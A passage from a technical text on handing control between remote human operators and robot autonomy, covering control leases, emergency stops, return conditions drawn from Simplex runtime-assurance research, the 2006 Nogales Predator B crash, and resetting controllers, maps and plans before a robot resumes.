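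MAVLink's developers have proposed a message that would at least show pilots whether manual commands are coming from a radio controller, another device, both at once or neither. A pilot who expected to have sole control has reason to worry if the message shows both.

### Two operators, broken networks and crashed consoles

Two operators might accept the same request at the same moment. If the robot issues the leases, it gives lease 8 to the operator whose claim arrives first and sends the other a refusal with the owner's name. A supervisor who takes control by force gets lease 9, and the first operator's commands then fail. If the robot is moving when this happens, it should stop before obeying the supervisor, who may not know that it was in the middle of a turn.

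Issuing leases from the control centre is riskier than having the robot issue them. If the centre runs in two buildings and the connection between them breaks, the system in each building may treat the other as failed and issue its own lease 9 to a different person. The robot would then receive two streams of commands with the same lease number, so it couldn't use the number to choose between them. If the robot issues the numbers, a broken connection elsewhere can't produce two owners.

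If the connection between the robot and the console breaks, the console must stop showing the operator as the owner before the robot could give control to somebody else. This does not require synchronised clocks, as long as the two clocks run at the same rate. Suppose each renewal lasts three seconds, and the console sends one at 0.00 seconds that reaches the robot at 0.08.

console's deadline = time it sent the renewal + 3 s = 3.00 s

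robot's deadline = time it received the renewal + 3 s = 3.08 s

The operator's ownership expires on the console at 3.00 seconds and on the robot at 3.08. This gap is harmless because she has stopped sending commands by then. If the console instead counted from the robot's reply, which might arrive at 0.16 seconds, it would show her as the owner until 3.16, and somebody else could already be driving during the last 0.08 seconds.

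A console that crashes and restarts shouldn't reload its old lease from disk. Some of its commands from before the crash may still be in transit, and the robot would accept them along with the new ones. If the console has to request a new lease, the robot can reject any commands sent under the old one.

The autonomy software can also crash while it has control. Control shouldn't then pass automatically to the operator who last drove the robot, because she is probably helping another robot. The robot should go to its safe state and send a new request.

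### Stopping without ownership

A stop button that anyone can press has to work without a lease, because a technician on the pavement has no time to acquire one while the robot is rolling towards someone.

The operator's console should also have a stop button that doesn't depend on her lease. Suppose she returns control and, a tenth of a second later, sees a child run out. She presses the brake, but her lease has ended, so the robot rejects the command as it would any other expired one. She is most likely to need to stop the robot just after the handback, while she is watching it drive off, so the button should keep working for as long as she is watching.

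Neither pressing nor releasing the stop button should make anyone the robot's owner. If the planner still owned the robot, it could start moving again as soon as somebody released the button, while a technician was still bending over a wheel. It is safer for the stop to cancel the current lease. Somebody then has to acquire a new one, after a check around the robot, before it can move.

### When the operator and the robot disagree

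Ownership determines whose commands the robot accepts, but not whether it should carry out a command that appears dangerous based on its sensor data. If the operator owns the robot and tells it to go forward while its software detects a person in front, either the operator or the software must override the other.

The status bar in Tener and Lanir's remote-assistance interface shows the control owner as the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver. As an assistant, the operator presses buttons such as "Bypass from Left", and the car works out the steering. In terms of leases, she holds the main lease and the car's planner works under a sub-lease from her. When she returns control, the sub-lease ends too, so the car should make its own plan instead of finishing hers.

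Tener and Lanir tested the design with 14 people, 12 of whom had extensive experience of operating ground vehicles remotely. All but one found it realistic and desirable to guide a car with such commands, though one of those in favour thought the commands would be enough in only seven cases out of ten. The study is good evidence of what experts found confusing. It is weak evidence of how they would behave in a real conflict with a car, because participants only clicked through a prototype of 175 prepared screens on a video call.

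One participant thought the display showing who had control meant that control had passed to the passenger. Several others were unsure about the command "Progress Slowly". One asked whether the car would slide forward and stop, or move a fixed distance. Another participant distinguished commands that the car carries out by itself from those that take effect immediately. This difference matters when the operator returns control, because the car might still be creeping forward if "Progress Slowly" has no fixed end. A command of this kind should therefore end after a set distance, such as two metres.

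Other tools in the interface let the operator correct what the car perceives. She can select an object and mark it as free space, or tell the car that what looks like a falling rock is a plastic bag. These corrections give her much more power over the car than suggesting a route does. A car that receives a bad route can still brake for a cyclist in the way, but if the operator has marked the cyclist as free space, it may not brake.

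A sensible starting rule is that either the operator or the robot's software can stop the robot, but both have to agree before it moves. Waymo's example of the car that waited for a cyclist its assistant had apparently missed supports this rule. The school bus case shows the rule's limits, because the assistant and the software agreed and were both wrong.

The rule also has a drawback. The robot called for help because its own judgement wasn't good enough, yet a veto lets that same judgement overrule the operator. If its software mistakes steam from a drain for a wall, the robot will refuse every command to drive through the steam. The operator can then only send a technician, and the wait could be fatal if the robot is on a level crossing.

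The operator probably needs a way to overrule the robot, within tight limits. She might have to mark the object she wants the robot to ignore, confirm that she can see the ground behind it, and accept that the robot will move only at walking pace. Contact sensors should still be able to stop the robot, because a view from a distant camera doesn't justify continuing to push against something solid.

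The operator's correction should also expire when her lease does. Otherwise the autonomous system would keep treating that patch of road as empty, even after the steam had cleared and someone with a pram had stopped there.

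## Conditions for letting the robot resume

An operator who has steered a delivery robot past a skip may press the button to return control before the robot is ready to drive. One wheel could still be hanging over the kerb, or the drop into the road could have knocked a camera out of alignment without her noticing. She also has a reason to finish early if another robot is waiting in her queue.

The system should therefore treat the button as a request. The robot checks its return conditions, and control returns to it only if they are all met. If one fails, the operator keeps control and her console shows which one failed so that she can address it.

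| Return condition | Test at the skip | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The original cause is gone | The planner finds a path along the pavement from the robot's new position | Another skip may stand just out of view |
| The robot is inside its operational design domain | The robot is on the pavement, and the light and weather are within its limits | A position error of a metre can hide the fact that it is still in the road |
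| Sensors and actuators are healthy | The cameras deliver fresh images, and the brakes and steering respond to small test commands | A bent wheel may show up only at speed |
| The robot can still reach a safe state | It has enough battery, grip and clear space to stop and stay stopped | Someone may step into the space a second later |

The original cause of a stop is easy to define wrongly. If a skip blocked the robot's route, the cause was the lack of a path, so a detour resolves it even though the skip is still there. A sensor that failed and then recovered by itself is more worrying. If a loose cable caused the failure, the next bump may cause it again, so the robot should need a longer test or a technician's approval before it resumes.

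The robot should not combine these results into a score, because a full battery would then make up for a blind camera. It should count a missing result as a failure. It should also repeat the quick tests just before it moves, because after the first round, updating its controllers and plan takes time.

### The return rule in the Simplex architecture

The last condition in the table has a precise mathematical form. It comes from runtime assurance, which makes it possible to use software that can't be fully verified by monitoring the software while it runs. Many such systems use the Simplex architecture, which has two controllers. The advanced controller performs well but may make dangerous mistakes, so a simpler, trusted controller is designed mainly for safety. A decision module checks the machine's state at regular intervals and switches to the trusted controller when danger is near. *Run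 Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, an aircraft system whose trusted controller performs a fixed roll and pull-up to avoid hitting the ground.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the original Simplex, the advanced controller stayed disabled until somebody re-enabled it by hand. Later designs added automatic switching back to the advanced controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), for example, the decision module returns control once the system is "safe and stable".

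Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, turned that idea into a condition that software can check. In slightly simplified notation, the advanced controller may resume from state s only if:

Reach(s, any, 2Δ) ⊆ R

- s is the robot's present state, such as its position and speed.
- Δ is the time between two checks by the decision module.
- Reach(s, any, 2Δ) is the set of all states the robot could get into within 2Δ, whatever commands the advanced controller sends.
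- R is the set of recoverable states, from which the trusted controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.
- ⊆ means that the first set lies entirely within the second.

The condition covers the next two intervals because the trusted controller also runs only at intervals. If the robot starts to go wrong immediately after it regains control, the decision module will detect this at its next check, up to Δ later. The trusted controller may need up to another Δ before it acts, and the robot must still be recoverable at that point.

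In remote driving, the trusted controller is the robot's own stopping routine, and the advanced controller is its autonomy. The remote operator does not count as a trusted controller, because nobody has proved that she will keep the robot safe. The condition then means that the stopping routine could still prevent a collision even if the autonomy sent the worst possible commands immediately after the handback.

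### A robot facing a wall

Suppose the delivery robot is standing still, facing a wall, and can move only forwards. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at 3 m/s². The decision module checks every half second, so 2Δ is one second. The worst thing the autonomy could do is accelerate at the wall for that whole second. The robot would then have to stop in the space that remained:

distance needed = ½ × acceleration × time² + (acceleration × time)² ÷ (2 × braking)

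= ½ × 2 × 1² + (2 × 1)² ÷ (2 × 3)

= 1 + 0.67, or about 1.67 metres.

The robot may resume if the wall is 3 metres away, but if the wall is only 1.5 metres away, the operator has to move the robot first. A robot rolling at 1 metre per second would need 3.5 metres, which is a good reason to return control at a standstill. Checking every quarter of a second would cut the distance needed from a standstill to about 0.42 metres.

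This calculation assumes nothing about the autonomy except the limits on its commands, which is useful when the autonomy is a neural network that nobody can fully analyse. But it also rules out many returns that would have gone well, because it allows for commands a working planner wouldn't give, such as accelerating towards a wall. In a narrow alley, the condition might never be met.

Phan and colleagues offer a less cautious rule that simulates the actual advanced controller for a number of steps and returns control if the trusted controller would not have to intervene. This permits more returns, but it relies on the simulation being accurate. They argue that the choice of return rule does not affect safety because the decision module can always switch back to the trusted controller, but this holds only if that switch works every time.

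### SOTER's crashes

Desai and colleagues flew a simulated drone between random points in a model city for 104 hours, covering about 1,500 kilometres. A trusted controller took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had ordered the switch to the trusted controller, but the computer did not run it soon enough.

The researchers' proof of safety assumes that each program runs on schedule, but their ordinary operating system did not guarantee this. They believed a real-time operating system would prevent the crashes and left that for later work. The robot should therefore test its stopping routine under full computing load before the operator leaves.

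The tests also left out much of what makes a street difficult. All the obstacles were stationary and on the map, and there was no wind. A rule that covers everything the robot might do can still fail to account for a child who walks in front of it, unless R also allows for how people might move.

Returning control to the advanced controller saved time, as expected. On one course, the drone took 10 seconds with only the advanced controller, which could collide with obstacles, 24 seconds with only the trusted one, and 14 seconds when it switched between them. Across the long simulation, the advanced controllers were in control more than 96 percent of the time. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) later extended the framework to more types of robot.

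### Rapid switching and how to prevent it

A robot that barely passes its return conditions may fail them again almost immediately. Suppose the wall is 1.70 metres away, just over the limit, and the autonomy accelerates towards it. Half a second later the robot has covered 25 centimetres and is moving at 1 metre per second. It would now need 3.5 metres of clearance but has only 1.45, so the stopping routine brakes. The operator, who has just moved on to another robot, gets a new request.

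The stopping routine can't fix this by itself, because it leaves the robot even closer to the wall. SOTER requires the trusted controller to bring the robot back, within a finite time, to a state from which control can return. Phan and colleagues' simulated rover, for instance, brakes, turns to a clear heading and drives away from the obstacle. If a delivery robot can only brake, the operator has to turn it and drive it away.

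Control can also switch back and forth between the robot and the operator when a measurement hovers around a limit. A common way to measure uncertainty is to run several neural networks, trained slightly differently, and calculate how much their answers disagree. Suppose this gives a number from 0 to 1, and the robot calls the operator when the number rises above 0.6. If the robot also takes control back as soon as the number falls below 0.6, a small flicker in the video could switch control several times in a few seconds.

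As with the humidity limit in Brettin and colleagues' example, adding a second, lower threshold solves the problem. Engineers call this hysteresis. The robot can also wait until the number has stayed below that threshold for a minimum time. The table compares the single threshold with a rule that returns control only after five seconds below 0.3. Each reading lasts until the next row.

| Time | Uncertainty | Control with one threshold, 0.6 | Control with 0.6, then five seconds below 0.3 |
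|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.65 | Operator | Operator |
| 2 s | 0.55 | Robot | Operator |
| 4 s | 0.62 | Operator | Operator |
| 6 s | 0.28 | Robot | Operator; the timer starts |
| 9 s | 0.35 | Robot | Operator; the timer resets |
| 11 s | 0.25 | Robot | Operator; the timer starts again |
| 16 s | 0.22 | Robot | Robot, if the other conditions pass |

Designers sometimes add a minimum dwell time, a period after each switch during which control may not change again. The dwell time should never delay a stop. If the robot resumes and a cyclist appears one second later, the robot has to brake immediately, even if the dwell time keeps it from calling the operator for another four seconds.

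Designers have to choose uncertainty thresholds for each robot by checking which readings came before trouble in recorded drives, because an uncertainty of 0.3 does not mean a 30 percent chance of failure. Waiting helps less than it seems to when the robot is standing still, because five seconds of video of an unchanging street may contain little more information than one picture. A network that misreads the picture will probably misread it for all five seconds.

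### Margins in published designs

Phan and colleagues' rover gives a concrete example of separate thresholds. It has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.2 metres to stop. The designers add 0.2 metres of clearance and 1 centimetre for gaps between the sensors. At full speed, the trusted controller therefore takes over if the rover would otherwise come within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. To get control back, the neural network has to wait until there is room for five more steps of a tenth of a second at top speed:

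return distance = 5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 metres

The extra 0.4 metres prevents another takeover for at least the next four steps. The researchers found that the exact size of the margin made little difference to how their systems behaved.

SOTER's battery rule has a much wider gap. The drone lands when its charge might soon be too low to land safely, and it can resume normal flight only above 85 percent. With one threshold for both, it might take off after a minute of charging and have to land again almost immediately.

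*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses a ratio instead of a distance. Its software calculates a number, V, that grows as the machine moves away from a stable condition. The trusted controller can recover the machine within a region whose edge is at V = c. The advanced controller may resume only when V is at most α × c. If α were 0.5, for example, V would have to fall to half its value at the edge.

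A robot's safety margin can also depend on its neighbours. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) give each robot a safety measure for itself and one for each robot nearby. The trusted controller takes over if any measure could reach zero within one step. It hands control back only when every measure would stay above zero through several steps of the worst possible behaviour. Their proof assumes that all the robots follow the same rules, which a depot could arrange for its own fleet but not for pedestrians or other companies' robots.

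### Return rules for learned policies

Many robots now run on a learned policy, a controller trained on examples or by trial and error instead of programmed with handwritten rules. With these robots, it is harder to tell when the original cause is gone. If the policy failed because the scene was unlike its training data, it will probably fail again in the next scene of that kind, even if every sensor is working.

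Early rules for returning control came from research on teaching robots through human interventions. In LazyDAgger, published by Ryan Hoque and colleagues in 2021, while a person is in control, the policy keeps computing the actions it would take, and control returns when these are close enough to the person's actions. The threshold for returning control is stricter than the one for calling the person. ThriftyDAgger, from the same year, also requires a low estimated risk of failing the task.

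Comparing the policy's actions with the operator's is a good idea, because it doesn't rely on the policy's own confidence. But on a straight, empty pavement the test is too easy to pass, because the operator holds the steering still and almost any policy would do the same, including one that can't recognise a skip. The robot should therefore compare actions over a stretch that requires some decisions, such as a turn or a gap to pass through.

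Researchers now pay more attention to where the operator leaves the robot. In RaC, which Zheyuan Hu and colleagues published in 2025, the operator first moves the robot back to a state that is familiar from its training, then demonstrates how to complete that part of the task. If a robot arm has pushed a cup to the edge of a table, the operator might first back the arm away and return it to its usual starting pose. Similarly, the operator of the delivery robot would leave it in the middle of the pavement, facing along it, rather than at an angle just past the skip.

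Phan and colleagues tried to remove the cause of the takeover by retraining the policy while the trusted controller was in charge. They started a simulated rover from 10,000 random positions in a field of 12 obstacles, and the trusted controller had to step in on 456 runs. After about 71,000 small updates to the policy, they tested it by itself from 1,000 starting positions. Runs in which it would have needed the trusted controller fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the policy may have learned that field better than it learned to avoid obstacles in general.

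They also found a problem with training only on corrections. In a simulated balancing task, they trained some policies by replacing every dangerous action with a safe one and teaching the policy only the replacement. In testing, all 1,000 runs of each such policy ended in a dangerous action. Policies penalized for their own dangerous actions produced none. The experiment used trial-and-error learning, so the result may not fully apply to robots that learn by copying people. Still, a company that saves only the operator's good driving after each handoff may be discarding the more useful data, which is the record of what the robot was about to do.

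Retraining a robot's policy for a few minutes beside one obstacle, such as a skip, could make it worse somewhere else. An updated policy is new software, so a company that runs robots in public would do better to collect the data, retrain the policy at its office and test it there before any robot uses it.

### The Birmingham and Oxford experiments

Researchers at Birmingham and Oxford have tested whether the person or the software should decide when control changes. In the first study, *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (2016), Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues had people guide a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one area, noise in the laser scanner hampered the robot's autonomy. In another, the operator had to compare pictures of rotated shapes, which made driving hard.

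The 23 participants with usable data finished in 414 seconds on average when they could switch freely between driving and autonomy, compared with 430 seconds when they had to drive throughout and 484 when they had to rely on autonomy. When free to switch, they had about as few collisions as with autonomy alone and far fewer than with driving alone. Trained operators can evidently judge quite well when to return control, at least when the reasons are as obvious as they were here.

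Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, then let software switch control too. The software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed an ideal planner would choose, and switched control when the robot had been too far behind for a while. Sixteen of the earlier participants repeated the maze. In a second experiment, 12 people used a real robot to search real offices for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that represented victims.

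| Experiment | Who could switch control | Average time | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated maze | Operator only | 419 s | 10.4 |
| Simulated maze | Software only | 392 s | 3.1 |
| Simulated maze | Either | 374 s | 13.6 |
| Real offices | Nobody; the operator drove throughout | 366 s | None |
| Real offices | Operator only | 328 s | 9.1 |
| Real offices | Either | 350 s | 15.1 |

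The maze results seem to favour shared authority, but the operator-only times came from the experiment seven months earlier. The participants had practised the same maze since then, which could explain some or all of the improvement. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches when both it and the operator could make them.

In the offices, where the researchers varied the order of the trials, the advantage disappeared. Letting only the operator switch control was clearly faster than having the operator drive throughout, and shared switching did not differ significantly from either. With only 12 participants, this does not prove that shared switching is worse.

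The researchers attribute the result to a "conflict for control". For example, an operator might drive up to a hazard sign to read it. The software's goal was the centre of the room, so it would register a lack of progress and give control to the autonomy, and the operator would take it back. The software had to wait a couple of seconds after each switch before switching again, but this did not prevent the conflict because the operator's detour lasted longer than the wait. Hysteresis and dwell times help with noisy measurements, but not when the operator and the software have different goals.

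People who received more switches from the software also took longer. The switches may have slowed them down, or the software may have switched more often for people who were already struggling.

### Who should approve the return

These experiments are strong evidence against letting the robot take back control without the operator's agreement. She may be halfway through a manoeuvre whose purpose the software can't detect. The delivery robot could set off along the road while she is waiting for a gap in the traffic to get it back onto the pavement.

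The operator's decision isn't enough either, because she can't see a weak brake or a drifting position estimate on her screen and may trust the robot too much. One participant in the simulated maze said of the switching software that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful". That was true in the maze, where the worst outcome was a simulated collision.

The robot's self-assessment needs the most caution, because the software that failed to handle the situation may now report that it is safe to resume. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, so an uncertainty estimate based on their agreement may be low when they are wrong. The return conditions should therefore rely as far as possible on evidence from outside the policy, such as a brake test, a separate distance sensor or the robot's position on a surveyed map. The robot can also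 count its failures. If it has requested help twice in ten minutes on the same stretch of pavement, it should not resume there a third time, even if its estimated uncertainty is low.

Requiring the operator and the robot to agree before the robot moves is probably the best rule for the handback too. It helps more if they judge independently. Suppose the robot wrongly accepts 1 in 100 of the returns it should refuse, and an operator who checks for herself misses 1 in 20 of the same problems. If their mistakes are independent, 1 in 2,000 of the bad returns gets through. If she approves whatever the robot accepts, 1 in 100 still does. The console can encourage a separate judgement by having her confirm that the robot is on the pavement and that nobody is close to it before showing her the robot's own results.

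A joint rule can leave the operator unable to hand back control because the robot will not resume. This is less serious than a robot that will not leave a level crossing, because she can still drive it somewhere better and try again. She should not be able to override a failed brake test just to clear her queue. If the robot still will not resume, or her connection starts to fail, she can park it in a safe state and send a technician.

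## Updating the robot's controllers, map and plan before it moves

When the robot and the operator agree that the robot can resume, its software may still hold settings, positions and plans from before the stop. One mismatched setting led to the crash of an uncrewed aircraft near Nogales in 2006.

### The Nogales crash

The aircraft was a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B, flown by a pilot employed by its manufacturer, General Atomics. The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that the same lever did different jobs on the two consoles. On the pilot's console, pushing it forward let fuel into the engine, and moving it to the middle cut the fuel off. On the camera console, it adjusted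 the camera's iris and was usually in the middle position.

Early on 25 April 2006, the pilot's console froze. It had locked up nine times in three months, including twice that day before takeoff. The pilot moved to the camera console and transferred control to it. A checklist required him to match its levers to those on the first console before the transfer. According to *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, he told investigators that he was in a "hurry" and did not do so. A lever on the camera console was still in the middle, so the transfer shut off the engine's fuel.

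The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but could not tell why. The main display on the camera console did not normally show engine data, because a camera operator does not need it. Another screen normally showed warnings, but not in order of urgency, and the same tone sounded for every fault. A technician heard the tone and thought it meant a lost satellite connection.

The pilot then shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link routine, an automatic flight along a set path until contact returns. The aircraft began the routine, but without engine power it sank out of the ground antenna's range. It had also switched off its satellite link to save battery power. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody. The NTSB concluded that the second console had worked throughout, and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine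 if he had quickly diagnosed the problem.

This transfer was between consoles, but returning control to autonomy also requires state matching, which means that the new controller must start from settings that fit the machine's present state. The lost-link routine had a similar problem. It took over an aircraft with a closed fuel valve, and its makers had not programmed it to open the valve or restart the engine.

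The NTSB blamed the crash partly on the pilot's failure to use the checklist. He had only 27 hours on the Predator B, and the older model he knew better had no such lever. But the same thing had happened in July 2004 to a very similar aircraft, an Altair that the US Coast Guard was operating. Its engine stopped after the operators switched positions, and the crew restarted it. Because two crews had the same problem with this design within two years, it needs a safeguard beyond a checklist.

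After the Nogales crash, an interlock was proposed that would block the transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles disagreed. The NTSB could not assess whether it worked because Customs and Border Protection and General Atomics had not yet released the details. An interlock that only compares the two consoles might also fail when one of them has frozen, so there is good reason to check the levers against the aircraft itself.

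### Bumpless transfer

Somebody has to move a lever by hand to match the machine, but software can make the match automatically. In a method called bumpless transfer, the software sets a controller's memory so that its first command equals the command already in force.

A common design for a speed controller is:

u = Kp × e + I

- u is the command to the motors, from 0 (no power) to 1 (full power).
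- e is the error, the target speed minus the actual speed, in metres per second.
- Kp sets how strongly the controller reacts to the present error.
- I is the controller's memory. It grows while the robot is too slow and shrinks while it is too fast, so it ends up supplying the steady power that a slope or soft ground requires.

Suppose the operator's command is u = 0.40 when control returns, Kp is 2 and e is 0.1. The controller's first command will also be 0.40 if:

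I = u − Kp × e = 0.40 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.20

If the controller still has I = 0.70 from before the stop, its first command will be 0.20 + 0.70 = 0.90, and the robot will lurch forward. The old value might have built up while a wheel was pressing against a raised paving slab. A controller that keeps running in the background while the operator drives can build up an even larger value, because its commands have no effect and the error persists. Engineers call this buildup windup. When control changes, the robot should therefore set I using the command in force at that moment.

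This matches only the first command. If the planner then raises the target speed by half a metre per second, Kp × e jumps by 1.0, which is enough for full power by itself. The target should start at the robot's actual speed and rise gradually.

Returning control at a standstill avoids most bumps, but not on a hill. When the parking brake is holding the robot, the motor command is zero. A controller that copies this zero will let the robot roll backwards when the brake releases. A 50-kilogram robot on a 5-degree slope needs about 43 newtons of force to stay where it is. If its motors can supply 200 newtons, the memory should start at:

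I = 50 × 9.81 × sin 5° ÷ 200 = about 0.21

State matching can also help at the handoff. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that an operator controls by moving a second, matching pair of arms. While the software is in control, it sends the same commands to both pairs, so the operator's pair is already in the right position when she takes over. A motorised lever could have done the same on the Predator's consoles.

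### When the operator leaves a balancing robot

A wheeled robot can wait while its software restarts, but a standing humanoid would fall over. Treat the humanoid as a weight 0.9 metres above its ankles. If nothing corrects its balance, a small lean grows roughly like this:

lean after t seconds = starting lean × cosh(t ÷ √(0.9 ÷ 9.81))

Cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. A lean of 1 degree becomes about 14 degrees after one second.

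A fall in December 2025 shows what might happen when an operator leaves such a robot. At a Tesla event in Miami, an Optimus humanoid knocked over some of the water bottles it was handing out, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the gesture led some people online to speculate that a remote operator had been taking off a virtual-reality headset. Tesla did not immediately respond to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and BGR's *Tesla Optimus Robot's Public Failure Has To Be Seen To Be Believed* says that neither Tesla nor Elon Musk had commented. Remote operators had apparently controlled some Optimus robots at an event in 2024, which makes the guess plausible, but the cause of the fall is unknown.

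If the guess is right, the robot copied a movement that its operator never meant as a command, and then nothing kept it upright. A console can prevent this kind of accidental copying by making the operator switch off her control of the robot's arms before she touches her headset.

Designers can keep the robot upright by leaving the balance controller running on the robot the whole time, while the operator commands only the hands and the walking direction. The controller's memory then needs no reset when the operator leaves. The controller should read the arms' positions from joint sensors, since raised arms or a full tray shift the robot's weight.

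### Position and surroundings

Before it can plan, the robot has to relocalise by working out its position again from its sensors and map. Many robots estimate their position by counting wheel turns and correct the estimate when they detect a landmark. If one of the delivery robot's wheels spun in the air as it came off the kerb, the robot counted distance it never travelled.

If the robot's estimate of its direction is off by just 3 degrees, it will be half a metre off course after 10 metres, which could put a wheel back over the kerb.

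Relocalising can fail because the robot's software underestimates the uncertainty in its old position estimate. The software often rejects a landmark reading that differs from the expected one by more than three times the estimated uncertainty, because such readings are usually mistakes. With an uncertainty of 10 centimetres, the cutoff is 30 centimetres. If the robot is really 80 centimetres from its estimated position, the software will reject every correct reading and the estimate will stay wrong.

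Increasing the uncertainty before relocalising solves this problem. With an uncertainty of 1 metre, the cutoff becomes 3 metres and the correct readings count again. A wide cutoff also lets in some wrong matches, for example with an identical doorway 2 metres further along the street. The robot should therefore check its new position against a different kind of landmark, such as the line of the kerb.

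The robot's record of nearby objects will also be out of date. But if the robot deletes the record and starts again, it could lose track of a child standing below the view of every sensor and treat the space she occupies as empty.

To avoid this, the software should mark a place as empty only if a sensor has covered it recently. It should mark other places as unseen and keep the robot out of them until a sensor or the operator has checked them.

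### Loads, tools and settings

A robot arm's software needs to allow for the weight of whatever the arm is holding. For example, a 2-kilogram part held 0.6 metres from the shoulder joint twists that joint with a torque of:

2 × 9.81 × 0.6 = about 11.8 newton-metres

The shoulder motor pushes back with the same torque to hold the arm still. If the operator has put the part down but the software still compensates for its weight, the arm will jerk upwards when the autonomy resumes. If she has picked up a part that the software has no record of, the arm will sag. A part in the gripper also changes how much room the arm needs. A planner that treats the gripper as empty could swing a metre-long pipe into a shelf.

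The arm can estimate the part's weight by holding still and measuring the effort in its motors, and a camera can show the part's size. If the operator has changed the tool, the software also needs the position of the new tool's tip. If the new tool is 10 centimetres longer and the software still uses the old tool's measurements, it may drive the tip into the table.

Operators change other settings as well. To get the delivery robot past the skip, the operator might have switched off a proximity sensor that kept stopping it at the kerb, or zoomed a camera in. A policy trained on wide-angle images could misjudge distances through a zoomed lens.

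An unexpected camera view can mislead people too. In November 2006, another Predator B's camera interface malfunctioned during landing and changed the pilot's view. The NTSB reports that the pilot inadvertently steered the aircraft off the side of the runway.

The robot should save its settings at the handoff, compare them with the current settings at the handback and show the operator the differences. This is better than returning every setting to its default, which would also switch off the headlights that the operator turned on at dusk. Safety settings, such as those for the proximity sensor, should go back to normal automatically, and the operator can decide about the rest.

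### Which steps the operator completed

The robot also has to find out how much of its task the operator did. *Autonomous robot with on demand teleoperation* (Menon, Sun and Brantner, 2020), a patent assigned to Dexterity, describes an arm that moves items from a table to a conveyor belt. Sometimes an item lands on its side and the arm can't grip it. An operator can place the item on the belt, and then the arm should go on to the next one. Or she can just turn the item so that the arm can grip it, which leaves the arm to move it. If the software assumes that she always completes the step, the arm will sometimes leave an item on the table.

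In the patent's design, the robot keeps monitoring its position, its surroundings and the task's progress while the operator works, and it keeps looking for a next step that it can do by itself. If it later encounters something that doesn't fit its plan, it can make a new one. The patent contains no test results, so it doesn't show how often such a robot would judge the progress correctly.

The robot should usually judge progress by the result of the work. If an order calls for two tins and there is one in the box, the robot should add one more, whatever its log records about the operator's work. But some steps leave no visible result. A tight screw looks much like a loose one, so the operator should record that she has tightened it, or the robot should test it.

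Tang and Zhi estimate a task's progress by comparing the current scene with recordings. Their system stores images and actions from the demonstrations that trained the robot's policy. While the policy is in control, the system searches only a short stretch ahead in the best-matching demonstrations, because the task normally advances in small steps. While an operator is in control, it searches all the recordings, because the operator may complete part of the task. For example, if the operator has made the first fold in a towel, the system can match the scene to the stage just before the second fold.

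A wider search is more likely to find the wrong stage, since two stages may look alike but require different actions. The system therefore also compares the policy's proposed actions with the recorded ones. A single poorly matching camera view also lowers the score. Tang and Zhi tested the system on nine tasks. They report that it led to more success after retraining than manual intervention did, and that operators spent less time in control. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the wider search contributed.

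Recognising the stage isn't always enough, because the same action can serve different goals. A robot that gets control back with an apple in its gripper might need to put it on a plate, drop it in a basket or give it to someone. Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Want*, trained a model to infer the operator's goal from a few images of her work and a list of the steps already completed. The operator checks the model's answer and, if it is right, approves it as the instruction for the policy that takes over.

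The researchers scored how close each predicted goal was in meaning to the real one, with 1 as a perfect match. Their model averaged 0.82 on test recordings. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which they had not trained for this task, averaged 0.55. Their model's score fell to 0.72 when neither the action's description nor the goal's had appeared in training. A seriously wrong goal can still score well, because "put the apple on the plate" and "put the apple in the basket" are similar sentences, so the operator's approval is important.

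In five tasks with a real arm, people spent about 40 percent less time operating the arm with this model than with GPT-5.6 Luna, but each model had only five trials per task. The comparison also leaves out a simpler alternative, in which the operator tells the robot what to do next, which might take her only a few seconds.

### Old plans and queued commands

Once the robot has its position, surroundings and remaining steps, it can make a new plan that reuses parts of the old one.

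| Part of the plan | What to do at the handback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Keep it, unless the operator changed it | The groceries are still going to the same address |
| Route through the streets | Check it | The robot may now be on the other side of the road |
| Path for the next few metres | Discard it | It starts from a place the robot has left |
| Queued motion commands | Discard them | The robot computed them for an earlier scene |
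| Emergency plan | Recompute it | The nearest safe place to stop may have changed |

Operators can easily forget to update the emergency plan, because an outdated plan does no harm until the robot needs it. The NTSB found that one Predator pilot had set an altitude for the lost-link routine at the start of a mission but did not raise it when the aircraft reached an area that required a higher one. If the aircraft had lost its link there, it could have flown below its approved altitude.

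Queued commands are more immediately dangerous. If the robot has 20 commands left over and executes 20 per second, it could drive for a second on instructions for a scene that has since changed. At 1 metre per second, it would travel a metre, possibly in the wrong direction.

Leases block late commands from the operator, but they may not block old commands from the autonomy software. If the software computed a command before the handoff but attaches the lease number only when it sends the command, it would attach the new number after the handback, and the robot would accept the command as current. Each command should therefore also carry the time of the camera image or sensor reading the software used to compute it, so that the robot can reject commands that are too old.

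### Memory in learned policies

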